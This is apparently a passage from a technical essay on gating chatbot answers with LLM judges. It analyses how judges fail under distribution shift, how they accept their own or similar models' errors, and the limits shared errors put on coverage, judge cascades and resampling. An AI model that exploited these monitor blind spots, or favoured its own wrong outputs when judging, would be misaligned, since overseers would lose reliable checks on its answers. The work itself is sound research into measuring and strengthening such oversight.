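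On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, many of the judges' accuracies were close to the 50% that guessing would give. A new threshold wouldn't have helped much, since one judge's AUROC on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the style of prompt. The effect of prompt style also depended on which model wrote the output. Outputs from plain, unaltered requests were among the hardest to judge when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them, with one judge right 45% of the time, but the same judge was right on up to 58% when Gemma-27B wrote them. After testing single changes, an operator should therefore test the combinations most likely to occur, such as a new generator on a new subject.

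The near-chance accuracy comes from a skewed sample, so it doesn't show how often the judges are right in general. People labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and they found just 1,437 of those 6,642 harmful. The sample therefore consists mostly of cases that a similar system had got wrong, and it leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right.

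Harm judging also differs from entailment judging, where a source settles the question, at least in principle. These harm judges had only the request and the output, and the labelling rule depended on whether the model had tried to comply, so even instructions that wouldn't work could count as harmful. Some of the prompts also came from methods that search for outputs a judge will flag, whereas a museum chatbot's outputs usually aren't selected for their effect on a judge. The figures shouldn't be applied to entailment judges, but the interaction between generator and type of request could easily affect those judges too.

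### When everything changes at once

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a fine-tuned encoder used to classify whether an AI's written reasoning was safe. The task was part of PAN, a series of shared competitions in text analysis. The encoder's macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the two classes) fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 in test.

The drop is real, but it can't be attributed to a single cause because length, language and subject matter all changed at once. The training texts were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in one language, while the test texts averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. Three test sets, each differing from the training texts in only one of these ways, would have shown whether the operator of such a classifier needed shorter training examples, translated ones or something else.

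A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored higher than the encoder in validation (0.793) but lower in test (0.500), so anyone choosing between them by validation score would have picked the wrong one. Condrey makes the stronger claim that the model with the best validation score had the worst test score, but two methods in his own results did worse in test, with 0.362 and 0.350.

His most useful idea for a gate was to count how often each feature that a classifier relied on appeared in the new text, which requires no labels. In a related task, telling AI-written solutions from human ones, a "Final Answer" marker appeared in 93.6% of the training texts and none of the test texts, so a classifier that had learned to look for the marker could no longer use it. An operator can make the same count for answer length, language, citations or any standard phrase. If a feature disappears,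 that is a reason to label a new slice before trusting the old rates.

### Whole categories, and a judge chosen beforehand

Whether a test includes any distribution shift depends on how the operator splits the data. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested a safety router, which sends each request to one of several models to try to get the least harmful answer, on 393 requests from seven categories. The router predicted harm with an AUROC of 0.856 when the split was random and every category appeared in both training and test data, but 0.651 when whole categories were held out. Sentence pairs, documents and customer questions also come in categories, so a random split is likely to overstate how well a judge will handle a new subject.

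Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model, and some pick that model after seeing the test results, which nobody deploying a system can do. Bhatti and Vaddina's main finding is how much this hindsight helps. Under random splits, the model chosen with hindsight produced harmful output 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points less often than the one chosen on training data. With categories held out, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 points.

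That was enough to change whether the router looked better or worse than a single model. With two models to choose from, the router's harm rate was 3.6 points higher than that of the model picked with hindsight, but 0.7 points lower than that of the model picked fairly. Even the second result doesn't show a clear advantage for routing, because in the median case the router and the fairly picked model did equally well.

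The size of the effect varies with the dataset, the judge and the categories of harm included. Three of seven safety datasets met the researchers' preregistered criterion. With all 44 models available, the advantage of hindsight was 11.3 points when a response counted as harmful if either of two automatic judges flagged it, but 1.2 points under one of those judges alone. With two models available, removing the copyright category cut the difference between held-out and random splits from 4.1 points to 1.1.

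None of these systems is an entailment judge, but choosing a judge for its test score also makes that score overstate its performance, and the overstatement may be largest where the shift is largest. The operator should choose the judge on familiar categories and use the held-out ones only to report its rates. If those rates lead the operator to switch judges, the replacement should be measured on held-out categories that played no part in the decision.

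## Measuring the errors that judge and generator share

A judge that does well on unfamiliar categories can still do poorly on the errors of one particular generator. Tests usually pool errors from many models, but a gate has to catch the errors of just one.

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and its judge accepts 90% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the gate releases 720 correct ones. If the judge accepts 10% of the wrong answers, as it did with other models' errors in testing, the gate also releases 20 wrong ones, so the selective risk (the share of released answers that are wrong) is 2.7%. If the judge instead accepts 30% of this chatbot's errors, the gate releases 60 wrong answers and the risk rises to 7.7%. The judge's overall accuracy hardly reflects this increase, falling only from 90% to 86%.

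A pooled test can also hide the problem. If the chatbot made one sixth of the wrong answers in the test set, the pooled false-accept rate would be 13.3%. That implies a selective risk of 3.6%, so an operator with a 5% limit would approve the gate.

The operator needs to know how often the judge accepts the deployed generator's own errors, and can measure this false-accept rate directly on a labelled sample of that generator's outputs. The sample doesn't show why a rate is high, though. The judge may accept too many errors from every generator, this generator's errors may be hard for any judge to detect, or the two models may make the same mistakes. A stricter threshold may fix the first problem, but if the models share mistakes, the operator probably needs a different judge or better evidence.

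### The generator-by-judge table

To tell these explanations apart, the operator can test several models as both generators and judges:

1. Have each model answer the same requests from the same sources. People label the answers without seeing any judge's verdict, and the operator keeps only the wrong ones.
2. Remove model names and any standard phrases that give away the author. Style may still reveal it.
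3. Have every model judge every wrong answer, in a new session, with the same prompt and with the threshold it would have in the gate.
4. Record the share of each generator's errors that each judge accepts. Since every answer is wrong, every acceptance is a false accept.
5. Use the verdicts on other models' errors to estimate how lenient each judge is and how hard each generator's errors are. Then compare each judge's verdicts on its own errors with what those estimates predict.

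Here is an invented table for three models, with the percentage of wrong answers accepted.

| Judge | A's errors | B's errors | C's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 33 |
| B | 33 | 33 | 50 |
| C | 33 | 33 | 50 |

Model C accepts half of its own errors and a third of other models' errors. Model B's verdicts are identical, so the difference arises because C's errors are harder to spot, not because C favours its own output.

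Model A accepts its own errors too often. This can be shown using odds, the number of errors accepted divided by the number rejected. On C's errors, A's odds of accepting are 0.5 and B's are 1, so A is twice as strict as B. B accepts A's errors with odds of 0.5, so A should accept them with odds of 0.25, or 20% of the time. A actually accepts 50% of them, which is odds of 1, so the odds ratio for its own errors is 4. The ratio is 1 for B and C. The method needs at least three models because two are not enough to identify which model's self-acceptance is responsible.

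Skipping the adjustment can lead to the wrong conclusion with real models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's mathematics. Gemini and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's answers, so Gemini's poor result on its own work is not by itself evidence of self-favouritism. All three were better at catching the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them.

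An operator needs about 62 wrong answers from each of the two generators to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-accept rates of 10% and 30%. If 20% of each generator's outputs are wrong, the operator would need to label roughly 310 outputs per generator. A full table with adjustments needs more.

### "Verification Mirage"

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a table for questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular finding. Six open-weight models answered questions from five datasets, and a language model marked the answers right or wrong against reference answers. An expert agreed with 98 of the 100 marks checked. Each of the six models then judged all 20,394 wrong answers, in a new session and without being told which model had written them, which produced 122,364 verdicts.

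Their statistical model has this form:

log odds of accepting = judge + generator + dataset + own error + question and answer effects

The "own error" term applies only when the judge and generator are the same model, and it has a separate value for each judge. All six values were positive, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

A judge might simply accept its own answers more often, whether or not they are correct. To check, Jin and colleagues had the models judge another 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The table gives the odds ratios from the main experiment, then how much more often a judge accepted its own answers in this second experiment, in percentage points.

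| Judge | Odds ratio, own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

On average, the judges accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers. Part of the effect is therefore general self-preference, which raises coverage as well as risk. The remaining 7.1 points (interval 2.2 to 12.0) are specific to errors. This difference varied widely between judges, and on the odds scale it was not significant for any individual judge after correction for six tests. The evidence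 that judges accept their own errors more often than other models' errors is much stronger than the evidence that their self-preference is greater for errors than for correct answers.

The jump from 10% to 30% in the opening example is an odds ratio of 3.9, well inside the range that Jin and colleagues found. But their odds ratios compare verdicts on the same question, which usually overstates the change in the overall rate. Their models were also small and did badly at a hard task, and they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. A text gate has a source to check against, so the effect there may not be the same size.

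The experiment doesn't identify the cause. It could be shared gaps in knowledge, a familiar answer style, or attestation bias, in which a model judges from memory and so tends to approve answers it would have generated itself.

### How alike different models err

A judge may share the generator's errors even if it is a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often choose the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

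When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by 2.2 points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered more than company on Helm, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often. So if an operator replaces a weak judge with a strong one from another company, the new judge will make fewer errors, but those errors may be more like the generator's.

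Some of this agreement may come from the benchmark questions rather than the models. A tempting wrong option misleads people as well as models. Where the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer, and the benchmark will count it as a shared error. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make few other errors.

Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the key for grading others. These judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. They understated the accuracy of stronger models. A judge that is given the source can rely on more than its own answer, so this setup is close to a worst case for a gate.

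A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. In seven of the nine datasets, most criteria were rating scales, such as those for learners' essays or chatbot replies. For each of those seven, they took each decision model's 12 most confident errors and checked whether the LLM judges repeated them.

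The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) and the Decider's in 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, the expected rates would have been 50.3% and 47.9%. These baselines are well above zero because they account for tendencies such as rating everything a little low. Confident errors matter most for a gate because raising the threshold removes them last.

The 96% probably overstates the problem for entailment. On datasets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, so some of these "errors" may be defensible. A yes-or-no task about health advice is a more relevant comparison for a gate, and the LLM judges still repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors on it, against an expected 24.8%.

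*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on items whose possible labels include "contradiction". All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. But about half of the confusions on those items were wrong "contradiction" answers. A gate that releases only entailed answers would withhold those outputs, so these errors could reduce coverage but would not let false answers through.

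### How much a different model family helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

shared false acceptance = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

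The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

The study covered 15 open-weight models, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets that include RTE, an entailment dataset. The comparison of model families used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but shared false acceptance rose from 8.4% within families to 8.9% across them.

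The formula explains why so little changed. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept the same 9.8% of false claims, so the second accepts 49% of those the first accepts, compared with 20% overall. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the shared rate to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 10% of false claims, the shared rate falls to 6.3%. In this example, halving the judge's false-accept rate helps more than changing its family.

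Some evidence also supports using a judge from a different model family than the generator. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), 12 models from four families checked one another's solutions and were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Across the 108 judge-generator pairs from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers when their own answers were more similar to the generator's.

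The results conflict less than they seem to, because the models in Gorbett and colleagues' study judged fixed claims that none of them had written. The researchers note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. Model family may also be a poor guide to which models share errors. Rates of shared false acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, a much wider spread than the average difference between families. An operator would do better to measure the errors that a few candidate judges share with the actual generator than to choose a judge by its maker.

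Some shared errors can be detected without labels. The operator gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "Children under 12 enter free" and "Children under 12 pay to enter". A consistent source can't support both, so if both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues built such pairs from four datasets. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that these double acceptances revealed 30% to 78% of the shared false acceptances in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low count doesn't prove safety.

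### A study that found little overlap

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The judges decided whether long research reports and records of coding agents met specific requirements, and the researchers compared their decisions with 2,458 human labels. The error sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding records. The researchers conclude that the judges differ in the errors they make and aren't interchangeable.

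The 16% overlap is not defined where it is reported. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items that both judges get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If the 16% is a Jaccard index, it is less reassuring than it sounds. For example, two judges that are each wrong on 80 of 1,000 items, and both wrong on 22, have a Jaccard index of 16%, yet they share more than a quarter of each judge's errors.

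| Measure | Value | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all items that both get wrong | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Jaccard index | 16% | 4% |
| Chance that one is wrong, given that the other is | 28% | 8% |
| Correlation | 0.21 | 0 |
| Same wrong verdict when both are wrong, on a yes-or-no task | 100% | 100% |

An 8% error rate is close to the three judges' rates on the research reports, where their balanced accuracy was between 91.4% and 94.7%. So a 16% overlap could mean that a judge is more than three times as likely to err when another judge has erred. The last row shows why this figure can't be compared with Kim and colleagues' 60%. Their measure is how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, and it is useless for yes-or-no verdicts, where two wrong models always choose the same option. A gate requires the measure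 in the third row, with the generator as the model known to be wrong.

The tasks also differ. Kim and colleagues' models answered from memory, where common misconceptions have the most influence, while Peng and colleagues' judges were given the evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch selected one judge's most confident errors, and their judges tended to share a bias toward harshness. Peng and colleagues counted every error, and their judges differed in strictness. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 often rejected work that met the requirement, while Gemini and Claude sometimes accepted work that didn't. An item can't be both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted, so mixing strict and lenient judges lowers the overlap in their errors. Only wrong acceptances are dangerous in a gate, and their overlap could be higher than 20.6%.

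### Changing the model or the context

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared several ways of reviewing 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and, according to the study's logs, also planted five errors in each. The reviewers, which included GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and Claude Opus 4.6 in various set-ups, then listed the problems they found.

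Using a new session made little difference by itself. The same model scored an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the text, which is not a significant difference. A second pass in the original session lowered the score to 21.7%. Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their judges always worked in new sessions and still favoured their own errors. When their models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they answered correctly 8% of the time and repeated the mistake 76% of the time.

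Adding another model helped. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did about as well as the mixed pair, with no significant difference, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the two models missing different errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, scored only 24.0% on its own, below Claude reviewing its own work.

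Song reports a Jaccard index of 41.2% for the errors that Claude and GPT-5.4 found. The errors they missed are more relevant for a gate. Claude missed 94, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65, which gives a higher index of 57%. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those Claude missed.

These figures are rough. An automatic matcher decided which errors a reviewer had found, and nobody audited it. It compared the findings with descriptions in Korean, and may have undercounted Claude's because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in this comparison were in English. The errors were also planted on request, so they may differ from those Claude makes unprompted. Still, the figures suggest that the best choice of reviewer depends on the material. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%, while on code Claude was slightly ahead, by 40.7% to 37.2%.

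### New evidence and checks outside the model

Giving the judge better evidence has the strongest support of the four remedies. Kumar and colleagues' judges did far better with the source document than without it, and a stronger model didn't make up for a missing source. Gemini Flash with the source had an F1 of 0.336 at finding errors, while the far more expensive Claude Opus without it had 0.217.

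The evidence given to a judge has to settle the point in question. Jin and colleagues asked five of their models whether a marked region lay to the left or right of an image's midpoint, or above or below it. The models were right 48% of the time with no extra information, 57% when given the coordinate that decides the question, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. For a claim about ticket prices, the museum should therefore make sure the judge receives the passage with the price, instead of just retrieving more pages.

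Jin and colleagues applied the same idea to a single model. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and the difference between the two answers becomes a narrow question about the image. A new session answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and its reply determines whether the first answer is accepted. The false-accept rate was 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. The balanced accuracies imply that the method also rejected more correct answers, with the true-accept rate falling from about 74% to 62%. A text gate could copy the approach by asking "What age limit does this page give?" and comparing the reply with the claim, though the study did not test it on text.

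Available evidence can also go unused. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model serving as annotator then listed the controls that would have reached each error. An independent judge reading the unused evidence would have reached 74% of the errors, checking beliefs against the outside environment 43%, and software tests or similar checks 21%. These estimates are the language model's informed guesses, since nobody reran the systems with the controls in place.

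Checks outside the language model therefore have the least direct evidence, though the argument for them is good. A program that compares a quoted price with the museum's ticket database does not rely on popular beliefs about museum prices, so it is unlikely to repeat the chatbot's mistakes. However, it can check only facts in the database, and the price still has to be extracted correctly from the chatbot's answer. The check can also be wrong because of mistakes made in building it. In the earlier SQL study, faulty reference queries caused errors in the test suite.

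## How shared errors limit what a gate can let through

Even if its judge never makes a mistake, a gate can release only a limited share of answers before its selective risk (the error rate among released answers) exceeds the target. If the judge shares errors with the generator, the gate may be unable to meet the target at any coverage.

### The limit for a perfect judge

If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the target is that at most 5% of released answers are wrong, a judge that made no errors could release all 800 correct answers. The target would also let the gate release 42 wrong ones, about 5% of the resulting 842, so coverage can't go above 84.2%.

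In general, at least 1 − *r* of the released answers must be correct, and only 1 − μ of all answers are correct. So coverage × (1 − *r*) can't exceed 1 − μ, which gives

coverage ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − *r*)

when μ is greater than *r*. If μ is already below *r*, the gate can release everything.

Kotte proved this in a June 2026 paper on when risk control can certify a model's outputs. The smallest share a gate must withhold is (μ − *r*)/(1 − *r*), which is 15.8% here. A more accurate generator lowers this minimum, but a better threshold or a larger calibration set does not. On the hardest questions Kotte tested, where 80% of answers were wrong, a gate with a 10% error target must withhold at least 78% of all answers.

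The limit is tighter when errors are partial. Suppose risk is the share of an answer's claims that lack support, the average is 20%, and no answer has more than half its claims unsupported. Withholding a half-unsupported answer removes less error than withholding a fully unsupported one, so the gate has to withhold more answers. In Kotte's general formula, 0.5 replaces both 1s, and the maximum coverage falls to (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.05), or 66.7%.

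Some guarantees, like the one in the earlier SQL study, cap wrong answers as a share of all requests, a measure Kotte calls effective risk. A perfect judge could then release the 800 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so the limit becomes 1 − μ + *r*, or 85%. This is close to the previous limit, but the two measures of risk can differ widely for a poor judge. A gate that withheld 75% of answers at random would give a wrong answer to only 5% of all requests, yet 20% of the answers users received would still be wrong.

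### The floor that shared errors set

Now suppose that the judge accepts a share *s* of the generator's errors at every usable threshold. The false-accept rate *a* can't be lower than *s*, and the true-accept rate *t* can't be higher than 1. Putting *a* = *s* and *t* = 1 into the formula for selective risk gives the lowest value it can take:

selective risk ≥ μ*s*/(μ*s* + 1 − μ)

If *s* is 25%, then 50 of the 200 wrong answers always get through. Even if the judge accepts all 800 correct answers and rejects the other 150 wrong ones, 50 of the 850 released answers are wrong, or 5.9%. Raising the threshold makes this worse, because it removes correct answers but none of the 50 errors. If it removed half of the correct answers, 50 of the remaining 450 would be wrong, or 11.1%. The gate therefore cannot meet the 5% target at any coverage above zero.

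Solving the same inequality for *s* shows how large a blind spot a target allows:

*s* ≤ *r*(1 − μ)/(μ(1 − *r*))

| Base error rate (μ) | Highest coverage, 5% target | Largest *s*, 5% target | Highest coverage, 1% target | Largest *s*, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.7% | 47% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 84.2% | 21% | 80.8% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 63.2% | 7.9% | 60.6% | 1.5% |

For an otherwise perfect judge, shared errors either leave the highest coverage unchanged or reduce it to zero. If 20% of answers are wrong (μ) and 15% of those errors always pass the judge (*s*), then 30 errors always pass per 1,000 answers. The 5% target allows 42, so the highest coverage is still 84.2%. At *s* = 22%, 44 errors always pass, which is over the limit, so the highest coverage is zero. Real judges also reject some correct answers, which lowers the largest allowable *s* in proportion. With a true-accept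 rate of 90%, the largest allowable *s* is 19% instead of 21%.

This derivation assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that μ and *s* describe the requests the gate actually receives, that the gate has no information except the judge's score, and that nothing replaces a withheld answer. It also assumes that the same errors pass at every usable threshold. This is the assumption most open to dispute, since a very strict threshold might remove some of those errors along with nearly all the correct answers. The operator has to decide how little coverage is still useful. The denominator matters here too, because the gate with *s* = 25% has a risk of exactly 5% over all requests, which meets the target, but misses the target when only released answers count.

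*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports figures from a judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, that scored 6,921 claims from RAGTruth answers against their sources. People had marked unsupported text in 1,206 of the claims.

| Threshold | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 254 (21%) | 1,098 (19%) | 5.2% |
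| 0.50 | 171 (14%) | 1,549 (27%) | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 108 (9%) | 2,217 (39%) | 3.0% |

Raising the threshold from the loosest tested to the strictest removed 146 errors and 1,119 supported claims. If the remaining 108 errors would pass at any usable threshold, *s* is 9% and the floor is 1.9%, so this judge can't meet a 1% target. But Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't test thresholds above 0.90, and a stricter one might catch some of the 108. All the claims also came from answers that another detector had flagged, so the mix of errors probably differs from what a gate would receive.

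A better generator doesn't necessarily lower the floor. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks whose basic tests miss some bugs. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. If an upgrade cut μ from 20% to 5% but raised *s* from 10% to 40%, the floor would fall only from 2.4% to 2.1%.

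Calibration can explain part of this effect. Iyengar also tested 19 reward models (models that score answers) on maths problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models than from the weaker one. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did so, about what chance would give. An operator who upgrades the generator should therefore recalibrate before concluding that the blind spot has grown.

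### Why more judges may not help

A gate can catch errors that one judge misses by using several judges and releasing an answer only if all of them accept it. If their errors were independent, three judges that each accept 30% of wrong answers would together accept only 2.7%.

Some wrong answers are more convincing than others. If 100 wrong answers consist of 50 crude mistakes that any judge accepts 10% of the time and 50 popular misconceptions that any judge accepts 90% of the time, the first judge accepts about 50 answers, 45 of them misconceptions. A second, equally good judge accepts about 41 of those 50. Its false-accept rate is 82% instead of 50% because the errors that pass one judge are the ones most likely to pass the next.

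Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, developed this into a theory. Each wrong answer has its own probability *q* of fooling a judge, so it gets past *k* judges with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. Let *m*<sub>*k*</sub> be the average of *q*<sup>*k*</sup> over the generator's errors. If the judges accept every correct answer, the share of released answers that are correct, which Han calls reliability, is

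reliability = (1 − μ)/(1 − μ + μ*m*<sub>*k*</sub>)

In Han's main example, half of all answers are wrong, each judge accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and two judges' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Judges | Reliability if errors are independent | Reliability if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
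| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

With five judges, the real failure rate is 20 times the rate an operator would expect if they assumed the judges' errors were independent. Testing a single judge wouldn't reveal this, because the two columns match in the first row.

No error in this example is certain to pass, so reliability keeps rising slowly. If a share *s* of errors fools every judge, *m*<sub>*k*</sub> can't fall below *s*, and reliability has a ceiling of

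(1 − μ)/(1 − μ + μ*s*)

which is 1 minus the floor derived above. Put another way, a chain of any length can multiply the odds that a released answer is correct by at most 1/*s*. With μ = 20%, those odds start at 4 to 1. With *s* = 25%, they can't exceed 16 to 1, or 94.1%.

Han has tested his method only on simulated verdicts, where it recovered the correlation he had built in. His theory also assumes that the judges are interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one model better than a chain of different models. He recommends spending money on judges with different training or evidence, but his theory describes those judges least well.

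The simulations show how hard a ceiling is to measure. Han compared a case in which 10% of errors always passed with one in which the same 10% passed 97% of the time, giving ceilings of 91% and 100% respectively. The two sets of data looked almost the same with five verdicts per error, and it took 50 to tell them apart. Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation, so an operator can learn from little data whether adding judges is likely to improve results less than expected, but not exactly where the improvement will stop.

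Adding judges can also do harm, because each one rejects some correct answers. Han gives a case in which a judge accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Reliability rises to 78.7% with five judges, then falls to 62.3% with twenty. In this case, correct answers that nearly every judge accepts are rarer than errors that nearly every judge accepts, so a long chain eventually removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. Coverage drops sharply well before that point. By Han's formulas, five judges would release about 12% of all answers and twenty would release less than 1%.

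Selective risk depends on the judge only through the ratio *a*/*t*, where *a* is the share of wrong answers accepted and *t* is the share of correct answers accepted. An extra judge therefore helps only if it lowers that ratio. Iyengar proved the equivalent condition for majority votes and tested it on real verdicts from eight LLM judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, moving from one verdict to a majority of nine raised *a* from 50.7% to 53.4% and *t* from 93.1% to 95.5%, which made the ratio slightly worse. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges, and voting can't correct a mistake that most judges make. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut *a* by a quarter and raised *t* by 7%. An operator needs a labelled sample to know which result to expect.

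*A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) similarly reports that majority voting helped when the verifier's errors were moderate and independent, but that the gain disappeared when the errors had a common cause.

Some published guarantees assume independence anyway. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) relies on a fresh context window for each query to the judge to make its evaluations independent. This keeps one verdict from influencing another, but the model can still repeat the same mistake.

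Running a judge several times helps when its misses are mostly random. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, one run of a checking pipeline caught 36 to 41% of the known errors, and three runs together caught 71 to 80%, close to the 73 to 80% expected if the runs were independent. However, these percentages largely leave out errors that every run missed, because the researchers audited flagged claims. Only about half of the flagged claims were real hallucinations, so a gate that withheld a claim after any flag would also withhold many correct ones.

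### Retrying until the judge accepts

Withholding an answer leaves the user with nothing, so some systems have the generator try again until the judge accepts. This gets around the coverage limit, which assumes one answer per request. It doesn't get around the floor. If every request is equally hard, an answer accepted on the fifth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. Iyengar's formula for the share of requests that get a correct answer within *n* attempts can be written as

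(1 − selective risk) × (1 − (1 − coverage)<sup>*n*</sup>)

with both rates measured on a single attempt. A gate with 77% coverage and 6.5% selective risk would answer 98.8% of requests within three attempts, and 6.5% of those answers would still be wrong.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested this limit on 144 generator-judge pairs, allowing up to ten attempts. The gain predicted from one round of judging matched the measured gain much better at ten attempts than at three, as expected if accuracy is approaching a limit.

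Retrying works less well than the formula suggests because real requests differ in difficulty. Suppose 800 of 1,000 requests are easy, with 5% of answers wrong, and 200 are hard, with 80% wrong. The average error rate is still 20%. The judge accepts 25% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones in both groups.

| Attempts allowed | Requests answered | Errors among answers added by the last attempt | Selective risk overall |
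|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 18.8% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 37.6% | 9.6% |
| No limit | 100% | – | 11.7% |

Most easy requests leave the loop after one attempt. On hard requests, the model keeps generating wrong answers until the judge accepts one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They had models write up to 200 programs for each HumanEval task, used the benchmark's basic tests as the judge, and checked accepted programs against a much larger set of tests. The share of accepted programs with hidden bugs rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for the Code Llama models. When they counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each buggy one as a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even assuming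 computing was free. With a large enough penalty per bug, the best number of attempts was zero.

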